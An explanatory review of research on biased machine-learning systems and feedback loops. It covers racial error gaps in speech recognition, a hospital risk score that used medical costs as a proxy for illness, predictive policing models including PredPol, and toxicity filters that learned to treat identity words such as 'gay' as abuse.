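*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison, though the products it tested have since changed many times. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded for other research. The 73 Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. Koenecke and colleagues chose 2,141 snippets from each group so that the two sets were similar in length and in the speakers' age and gender.

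The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

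Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. They ruled out vocabulary, because Google's system could produce nearly 99% of the words that speakers in each group used. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers tested public ones such as GPT-2. Overall, the Black speakers' word sequences were slightly easier for these models to predict, partly because those speakers used fewer different words. But the models had trouble with AAE grammar. For example, "he a pastor" was far less predictable to GPT-2 than "he's a pastor".

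The most telling test compared 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". Within each pair, only the sound could differ. Apple's error rate was 28% for Black speakers and 12% for white speakers, and Microsoft's was 13% and 7%. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the training audio included too few Black speakers.

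This test shows that differences in pronunciation and rhythm are enough to produce a gap. It doesn't rule out that grammar also contributes, because phrases that speakers in both groups happened to say are unlikely to contain much grammar that only one group uses.

### Old tapes and different regions

Two features of the recordings could have exaggerated the gap. The Black speakers lived in the East and the white speakers in California, so some of the difference might be regional. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates, were recorded on cassette in 2004, while all the others were digital. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged both points but thought them unlikely to change the main result.

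Li and colleagues tested the second point with Whisper. Its error rate was 56% on the Princeville tapes, but 25 to 27% on interviews with Black speakers in Georgia. They then tested 316 utterances from a documentary, recorded with professional equipment, in which Princeville residents talk in much the same way. The error rate was 29%, so the tapes' recording quality seems to account for a good part of Princeville's high error rate.

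The comparison is imperfect because people may speak more carefully in front of a film crew. The documentary is also on YouTube, so it may have been in Whisper's training data, which came from the internet. Li and colleagues did not test any white speakers, so their result doesn't show how much of the racial gap would disappear with better equipment. They also found that the wording of the Princeville interviews was unusually hard to predict from the other interviews, so both dialect and tape quality set that town apart.

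Poor recording quality cannot explain the whole gap in the 2020 study. The Washington interviews were recorded digitally in 2016, yet their median error rate was 31%, compared with 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County. Rochester's median was 20%, close to the Californian figures. A linguist counted features of AAE in a sample of the snippets. Princeville had about four times as many per word as Rochester, with Washington in between, and the error rates followed the same order.

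*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using recordings made under the same conditions in one region, Washington State. Speakers read single words inside a fixed phrase, "write ___ today", which leaves almost no room for differences in grammar. Across four commercial systems tested in 2022, the average error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was 10 points for both Apple's and Google's systems and 2 points for Amazon's, while IBM's had no gap. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could shift these averages considerably. Still, the average gap is in the same direction as before, and it is smaller, as one would expect when speakers carefully read single words.

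### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, and many people hope that larger models trained on more data will eliminate such gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent (American or southern British) and the accent with the most errors.

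The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It narrowed significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets, and on one of those it widened again with each of the most recent releases. None of the datasets covers African American English. They contain mostly speech from people who speak English as a second language, along with speech in accents of the British Isles. The study therefore tests whether scale will solve the problem in general, but does not measure the gap for Black Americans. With only 16 systems per dataset, the study could also have missed a slow improvement.

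Metzger and colleagues plausibly attribute the uneven progress to how developers test their systems. Developers check every new system on mainstream American speech, so they notice when it gets worse, but they check other accents only occasionally. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, 12 gave any attention to variety of accent. The largest setback was between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, a system for more than 1,000 languages. On one set of sentences, MMS's error rate was 65 percentage points higher for speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda. But the two systems come from different companies with different aims, and users did not necessarily switch from one to the other. The example shows how badly a new system can do on an accent its makers did not test, but not necessarily that a product got worse for its users.

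The newest evidence on AAE concerns which features cause the errors. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) found that the habitual "be" caused problems for Google's system and for DeepSpeech, an open system. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, November 2026) compared a feature of grammar, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "she happy", with a feature of pronunciation, dropping the last consonant of a word such as "test" so that it sounds like "tes". The study ran five freely available systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 Black speakers.

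When a speaker left out "is" or "are", the error rate for the utterance was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than when the speaker included the word. In utterances that also contained words like "test", the difference was 3 to 9 points. Dropping a consonant in such a word made the software more likely to get that word wrong, but raised the error rate for the whole utterance by at most about 3 points. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, with no sign that one made the other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these features did not reliably shrink.

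This result and Koenecke and colleagues' finding that pronunciation was to blame can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Dropping a final consonant is only one of many differences in pronunciation, and Scott and colleagues found that vowels mattered a good deal. Mojarad and Tang also used software to detect whether a speaker had dropped the consonant, and it agreed with one human listener 64% of the time and with another only 41%. Such mislabelling usually makes a real effect look smaller. Part of the grammar effect may also be harmless to users, because a system that "corrects" "she happy" to "she is happy" has a 50% error rate but preserves the meaning.

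The five systems are also far from the best available. The most accurate was the smallest version of Whisper, with an average error rate of 28.5%, and the least accurate got more than half the words wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of how often current phones make them.

### The proposed loop, link by link

Koenecke described the suspected feedback loop in Inverse's *Listen to me*. If a phone's assistant understands only white users, it will collect only their speech, which skews the model behind future assistants. For this loop to occur, companies have to train on customers' recordings, misheard users have to react in a way that changes those recordings, and the next model has to be worse for their group as a result.

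Google's own researchers have reported that African American English (AAE) was scarce in some of the company's training data. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) trained a speech recogniser on anonymised voice-search recordings. Of the recordings that people had transcribed, only 5% came from southern states, and an AAE classifier labelled just 2% of those as AAE. Southern recordings labelled as AAE therefore made up about one in a thousand of the transcribed recordings, although the researchers estimate that more than 30 million people speak AAE every day.

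The figure is hard to interpret because AAE speakers may use voice search less than others, or they may use it as often but avoid AAE when they do. The program also found only 31% of the AAE recordings in one broad test. Not every recogniser is trained on its customers' speech. Whisper, for example, was originally trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

There is good evidence for part of the second link. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 Black users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Twenty-eight (93%) said they changed how they spoke so that the software would understand them, for instance by talking more clearly or avoiding slang. Some stopped using voice for particular tasks and did them by hand. "I might as well have typed it out myself," one wrote after correcting a dictated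 message.

Mengesha and colleagues picked people who had already said that the software made errors because of the way they spoke, so the 93% does not describe Black users in general. Everyone in the study also used voice technology at least a few times a month, which left out anyone who had quit using it.

Recordings support what the diarists reported. Newswise's *Machine Listening: Making Speech Recognition Systems More Inclusive* describes an experiment in which Black adults who had previously had trouble with voice technology asked the same questions as if to a voice assistant, a friend and a stranger. They spoke more slowly to the assistant and varied their pitch less. However, people of many backgrounds speak carefully to machines, and the experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show that Black speakers adjust more than others.

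In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few, so the errors did not depend on how participants spoke. Black participants who got the error-prone assistant felt more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and rated the technology less favourably than Black participants who got the more accurate one. White participants did not show this pattern. The same number of errors can therefore harm a Black user more, perhaps because it recalls being misunderstood by people. Low ratings are a reason to expect users to leave, but the experiment did not track whether participants did.

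If Black customers change how they speak to a product, the company's data could become distorted even if they all keep using it, as with the chatbot users who switched to English. The company might also conclude that its product works well for Black customers, because it would be measuring errors on their most careful speech.

Nobody seems to have shown the third link, in which a model retrained on such recordings does worse for Black speakers. A shortage of AAE in the original training data would be enough to explain the gap without a loop, and the gap could persist for years if each new model starts from the same shortage. To show a loop, researchers would need a series of models from one company, each trained on recordings that customers made with the previous model, and would have to test them all on the same natural speech. Only the companies have the material to do this.

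The software's errors could also enter its own training data through automatic transcription. Google uses a larger "teacher" model to transcribe many recordings, rather than paying people to transcribe them all, and the recogniser is trained on the teacher's transcripts. If the teacher mistranscribes an AAE speaker, the wrong words are treated as correct in training, like the pictures wrongly labelled "nurse" in Taori and Hashimoto's example. Yet when Garg and colleagues trained their recogniser on AAE speech that the teacher had transcribed, it made fewer errors on AAE, so the transcripts must have been right often enough to help.

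### Collecting more speech

That experiment tested the usual remedy of training on more speech from the group. Garg and colleagues had very little reliably labelled AAE, about 20 hours from linguists' interviews and 23 hours from YouTube. They used it to build the program that detects AAE, ran the program on Google's huge store of untranscribed voice searches, and kept those it identified as AAE. They then fine-tuned the recogniser by training the existing model further on this smaller set.

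The error rate on AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate on mainstream speech stayed at 5.2%, so the gap shrank from 25% to 15.4% of the mainstream rate. On short phrases with identical wording, the error rate on AAE fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, but the rate on other speech rose from 1.2% to 1.3%.

Choosing the version with the smallest gap would have been a mistake. When Garg and colleagues used AAE recordings from the South alone, the gap fell to 10.9%, but the error rate on AAE was 6.1%, slightly worse than before, and the rate on mainstream speech had risen to 5.5%. Much of the narrowing came from worse recognition of mainstream speech. The same program also chose both the training and the test recordings, so speakers whose AAE it fails to detect may have gained nothing, and the tests would not show this.

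When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on interviews with Black speakers, the average error rate fell from 34% to 27% on other utterances from the same collection, but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville documentary. The model had apparently adapted to the recordings as much as to the dialect. More training speech helps when it resembles what people will say to the finished product and is recorded in similar conditions, which may not be true of a few dozen hours of old interviews.

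Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on Black speakers in a setting where errors could affect someone's job. Their software transcribed tutors' lessons and then rated the quality of the teaching from the transcripts. Black tutors showed better teaching talk than white tutors when people made the transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when the software made them. Fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Tutors in this position cannot switch the software off, as a dissatisfied customer would.

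Some objections to the remedy concern how companies get the recordings. Garg and colleagues used existing customer recordings with identities removed. This is cheap and requires no studio visits, but a person who asks a phone for directions has not obviously agreed to let software judge whether they speak like a Black American, and removing their name does not change that. A program that can pick out AAE among hundreds of millions of recordings could also help someone find AAE speakers for harmful purposes.

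Recordings made for research raise a similar problem. The collection that Li and colleagues used includes interviews from Washington in 1968 and 1969. Whatever those speakers agreed to, they are very unlikely to have been thinking of commercial speech recognisers.

Black American speakers supply speech data that a company lacks, and the company profits by selling the improved product. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech technology for AAE speakers and similar groups. Thirty-one came from machine learning and language processing, and two from linguistics. The reviewers found a growing number of technical fixes but little work on giving communities a say in how developers collect speech, build systems and answer for the results.

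These are strong arguments for asking people and paying them, but weaker ones against collecting the speech at all. Employers and courts can use recognisers on people who never chose them, and Ezema and colleagues' tutors would benefit from a more accurate one. Better recognition can also hurt the same communities by making eavesdropping easier, so consent to help a voice assistant should not cover every other use of the recordings.

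Measuring the gap takes far less speech than fixing it. Koenecke and colleagues found it in five companies' products using fewer than 20 hours of audio. They urged developers to test for such gaps regularly and publish the results. A company could do this with a modest set of recordings from paid participants, provided it asked them to talk as they do at home.

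## Risk scores built from hospital and police records

Some hospitals and police forces use software that learns from their records whom to help or where to patrol. These records are interaction data only in a loose sense, since patients choose to see a doctor, within the limits of their money and time, but people do not choose to be stopped by police. Still, the records can mislead a model in much the same way as a log of clicks, because they show how much contact people had with an institution, and engineers use them to measure something else, such as illness or crime. In the hospital case, Black patients missed out on extra care because their medical bills understated how ill they were. Police may also patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily because earlier patrols produced too many records there.

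### A score that predicted bills

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to one product's scores, its inputs and the quantity it predicted.

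The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and costs, but not their race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

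The cause was a proxy label. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software's makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year. It did this well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so checking only the accuracy of the predictions would have revealed almost no problem.

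But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, time off work or childcare. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

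Black patients had fewer records of routine care than white patients, averaging 4.3 outpatient visits a year compared with 4.9, despite having more illnesses. But they made nearly twice as many emergency visits, and their care cost more on average because they were sicker.

Accurate predictions can produce this result. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. The white patient sees specialists regularly and will have $10,000 in medical bills next year. The Black patient has trouble getting time off work, so misses some appointments and will have $8,200 in bills. A model that predicts both bills perfectly gives the white patient a higher score, although the two are equally ill. If each further condition adds $1,800 to a year's bills, the Black patient will reach the white patient's score only after developing a fifth condition. If engineers instead trained the model to predict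 the number of conditions, both patients would get the same score.

### Changing the label

In the study's best-known result, a simulated correction of the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the gap in illness was, but it uses each patient's race and later health, which a working score would not have.

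They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The last figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label alone, and it is still nearly double the share under the total cost label.

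Predicting who will be ill, or who will have an avoidable emergency, is closer to the purpose of these programmes than predicting cost. A hospital that wants to save money might prefer to predict cost, since the patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the model of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care.

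The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. People who have trouble getting appointments may have undiagnosed ones. If this is more common among Black patients, even the corrected model would select too few of them.

The researchers contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the maker then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They measured this reduction on past records, so it does not show how many more Black patients later got into a programme. They planned to include improvements in a future version.

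The original score turned a disparity in spending into a disparity in access to extra care. It could also have started a feedback loop. Patients who received the extra care would have more appointments and more bills, which could raise their next score, while those left out would still have low bills. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Police software has the opposite problem when officers have watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The main example is PredPol, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, it became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States.

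PredPol divided a city into squares about 500 feet across and predicted the rate of crime in each. Its method came from a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which one event makes others nearby more likely for a while. For each square, the predicted rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)).

Here μ is the square's usual rate and the *t*ᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each of those crimes temporarily raises the prediction, where θ determines the size of the increase and ω how quickly it fades. Police then patrolled the squares with the highest predicted rates.

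In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what this method would do with drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate it without police records. They combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents, and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of Oakland.

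Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published method on the police records for every day of 2011. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. The simulation had no feedback loop up to this point, because its patrols did not change the records.

They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data used for later predictions. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others grew larger than in the original run. This shows how a feedback loop could develop, but the 20% was an assumption.

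PredPol did not predict drug crime, and its supporters pointed out that it used crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered these objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data were in fact crime reports, including some that had not led to an arrest. Lum also argued that any police record would be skewed if officers or residents reported crime more often in some places than in others.

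Another objection was that people do not always take drugs at home, where the health survey would place them. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession. This makes the comparison reasonable for drug use, but weaker for drug dealing. The simulated loop does not depend on the comparison, because the extra incidents found would distort even data that were initially accurate.

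### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out when such a loop would run out of control. In their model, one officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district add no balls, just as a film site gets no clicks on films it has not shown.

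If a visit to either district has a 10% chance of finding a crime, the officer should divide the visits equally to match patrols to crime. But if the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A will get 60% of the visits on average, and so 60% of the new records. A's share doesn't tend back towards half. It drifts by chance at first and then settles, because each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills.

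The final share follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, the first colour's final share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. When true crime rates are equal, the system therefore tends to preserve an existing imbalance, though chance can make it larger or smaller.

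A slight difference in crime rates changes the result completely. Suppose the chance of finding a crime is still 10% in A but 11% in B. The right split is then 47.6% of patrols to A and 52.4% to B. If *x* is A's share of the visits, its expected share of the new records is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

If the officer starts by dividing the visits equally, A supplies 47.6% of the new records, which is the correct share. But when A gets 47.6% of the visits, it supplies only 45.2% of the new records, and when it gets 45.2%, it supplies 42.9%. Its share of the records is always lower than its share of the visits. Ensign and colleagues proved that all the visits eventually go to B.

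The loop can be very slow. If each district starts with ten records, then, ignoring chance, B will have twice as many as A only when B's total has grown 2,048-fold. With one visit a day, this would take nearly 800 years. The loop runs faster if the crime rates differ more, if officers find more crime, or if old records drop out of the data.

All three were true in Ensign and colleagues' simulation, which used the Oakland data. The district with the most police records had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day, and the district with the next most had 2.82. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, although dividing patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have sent only 56.7% of them there.

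Real police forces also learn about crime from residents, who can call for help whether or not a patrol is nearby. These reports make the loop much weaker. The system still gets the split wrong, but it no longer leaves a district without patrols. If residents' reports and crimes found by officers count equally in the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols in the long run, about one percentage point too few. For the two Oakland districts, it gives the first about 60% instead of 56.7%.

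That calculation assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes earlier simulations of Bogotá in which software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes. These districts could miss out on protection even if the data excluded crimes that officers discovered themselves.

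### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled districts. Their model draws a coloured ball from an urn to choose which of two districts to patrol. If the officer finds a crime there, the model draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. It therefore discards a larger share of the crimes found in the district that is patrolled more often.

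Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to either district, but A gets 90% of the patrols. In 1,000 visits, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The remedy keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. If the chance in B is 11% instead, the officer finds about 11 crimes there and the remedy keeps 9.9 on average, so the ratio of kept records still matches the ratio of the two chances. Survey researchers use a similar correction when they have interviewed some groups more than others.

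The remedy changes only the software's input data, so a police force could in principle use it without knowing how the software works. Reports from residents do not need the discount, because they do not depend on where patrols went. Ensign and colleagues tested the remedy on PredPol's method by simulating a year of patrols 300 times. With the remedy, each district's share of patrols was noisy but stayed around the correct level, whereas without it the share varied wildly between runs.

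A police force has to know where its officers have been to apply the discount, and the correction works only if what they find there reflects the true crime rate. If officers search more people on each visit to one district, they will find more crime there, and the extra crime will still count as a real difference after the discount. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy may also fail if crime reporting is uneven. The model also leaves out any crime that patrols prevent, although prevention is the usual reason for sending them.

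Giving up predictive policing software would not necessarily remove the feedback loop, because police also use past records to choose patrol areas by simpler methods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* simulated policing in Baltimore and found similar problems with traditional hot-spot policing. Over 300 days, predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs, white neighbourhoods received too many patrols.

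### Who was arrested

Field studies can test whether real software changes who gets arrested. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had no other duties. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, and the officers did not know which.

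The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the areas on the map and days when analysts did. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arrests inside the mapped areas were about twice as common when the algorithm had chosen the areas. But those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher than in the analysts' areas and was lower in one division.

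This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial pattern of arrests much worse than the analysts did. It doesn't show that either method was fair, because the analysts' choices could have been biased too. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Brantingham and Mohler also had an interest in the result. Both helped write the main report on the experiment, and a later study of PredPol describes the group that wrote it as affiliated with the company.

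The experiment was also a poor test of the loop that Lum and Isaac described. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, crimes that victims usually report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for software that uses data on arrests, or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

That later study, *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021), examined what happened inside PredPol's boxes in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software used, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating boxes the old way in the background, so Jabri could compare the boxes officers received with similar ones they would have received without the change.

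Putting boxes on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. But it also widened the racial disparity in arrests for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents. For violent crimes, the disparity widened because police arrested fewer white people. For traffic incidents, weaker evidence suggests that police arrested more Black people.

Jabri's findings are compatible with the Los Angeles results because the two studies made different comparisons. In Los Angeles, officers had a map every day, and the experiment compared maps drawn by software with maps drawn by analysts. Jabri tested the effect of sending officers to a place at all. A police force could therefore find that its software is no worse than its analysts and still widen a racial gap by concentrating patrols.

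Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the data. If patrols prevent burglaries, the patrolled boxes produce fewer burglary records, which lowers their later predictions. But the predictions rise if patrols lead officers to record more traffic offences and the software uses those records.

The way officers patrol probably matters too. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh. Researchers predicted hot spots from reported crimes and emergency calls, and officers visited them for an average of 35.5 minutes a day. The department told officers to engage with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement.

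Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the hot spots that got these patrols than in similar ones that did not, and the number of Black and other non-white victims was 39.7% lower. The number of crimes prevented was small, at 24. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities. They stress that the results depended on the style of policing, and that aggressive patrols in the same places could do considerable harm.

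### The companies' defence and the systems in use

PredPol's main reply to its critics was that its software did not use race. The company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other systems, according to the American news outlet The Markup (2021). But leaving out race is not enough. The hospital score also left it out, and the disparity still entered its predictions through costs. Location can have the same effect in a segregated city.

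The company's better argument was that it used reported crimes, which are less exposed to the feedback loop than arrests. But that does not make its predictions neutral. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) summarises an investigation of predictions the company had sent to police in 38 jurisdictions. They disproportionately directed officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the surrounding area. This alone does not prove the predictions were wrong, since the true crime rates could also have differed.

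It is also unclear how much the predictions affected policing. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) did not find a strong correlation between predictions and arrests in the records that eleven departments shared. Reporters also asked departments whether predictions had led to arrests, and the few that answered either could not remember or said there had been none. Without records of where officers went, nobody can measure the feedback loop or apply Ensign and colleagues' discount.

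PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, but police are still interested in predicting crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists a model that predicts knife crime for West Midlands Police as a deployed example. According to the study, arrests are a poor proxy for offending, and differences in reporting can distort even data that contain no arrests. These are concerns about this type of system, not findings about how the West Midlands model treats any group.

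Other systems select people instead of places. Lum and Isaac describe a "heat list", based partly on arrest data, of about 400 people whom Chicago police considered likely to be involved in violence. One was a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record. A police commander visited him at home and warned him not to commit further crimes.

In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by the news site 404 Media about US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. If the units retrain their models on these stops, the models will learn little about drivers who weren't stopped. The report does not show that the units do this.

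### People who can overrule a model

A common safeguard is to let a person overrule the software. At the hospital, doctors made the final decisions about the care programme, but this did little to offset the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

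Human decisions can also affect what a model learns next. *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which engineers kept updating a model with the results of decisions it had influenced. Updating could reduce discrimination over time, but people with the power to overrule the model could prevent this and even make an initially fair model discriminatory.

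For example, suppose a bank's model underestimates how likely members of a group are to repay loans, but still recommends lending to a few of them. If they get loans and repay them, the data used to train the next version will include evidence that the estimate was too low. If a loan officer rejects them anyway, the data won't include that evidence, and the mistake will persist.

The evidence comes from simulations based on data from an investment game that Bauer and colleagues used, in which one player decides whether to trust another with money. The players were not doctors or police officers. Hospital staff have professional duties that such players lack, and police officers have different incentives.

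Despite this finding, there is still a case for letting people overrule a model. A doctor may know about an illness missing from the records, and overruling a bad score could get that patient into the programme. SAFE's *Algorithmic Discrimination*, a summary of related research by a German finance institute, recommends that organisations keep collecting new data and updating their models, and that they guard against continued discrimination by the models' users. A bank could check for such discrimination by recording every decision that overrules its model and seeing whether staff reject recommended applicants from one group more often than from another.

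## Toxicity filters trained on users' comments

Filters for abusive comments learn from labels that people create by reading and judging each comment, whereas hospital and police records are by-products of an institution's work. Both the comments and the judgements can bias a filter against a group. People use the word "gay" as an insult, so a filter can learn to treat the word as abuse. Raters who don't know African American English (AAE) may also mistake friendly remarks for offensive ones. Researchers have found both problems in experimental models and commercial products, but they have much less evidence that the problems grow as companies retrain their filters.

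The best-known filter is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment, gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and then decides whether to delete the comment, send it to a moderator or publish it. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026 (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), and platforms are turning to large language models to do the same job.

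### How "gay" became a warning sign

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe how Jigsaw built an early toxicity filter. They started with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had marked each comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of the discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise. They then trained a neural network to predict these labels from the text. They do not mention using complaints from readers.

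Early versions of these filters gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco et al., 2019) gives a similar example, in which filters rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless.

The cause was in the word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' test set were toxic. If the share was the same in the training data, 100,000 comments would divide roughly like this:

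| | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 | 58% |
| Does not | 9,312 | 90,188 | 99,500 | 9% |
| All comments | 9,600 | 90,400 | 100,000 | 9.6% |

By the same arithmetic, about 48% of comments containing "queer" were toxic, 38% of those containing "homosexual", and 11% of those containing "black".

The raters may have labelled all these comments correctly, but a filter can still do fairly well in training by reacting to the word alone. If it flagged every comment containing "gay", it would be right 288 times and wrong 212 times. The filter could in principle learn to distinguish insults from other uses, but with only 212 harmless examples among 100,000 comments, training does little to push it to do so. In this extreme case the filter would also amplify the disparity, because it would flag 100% of the comments with the word when only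 58% were toxic.

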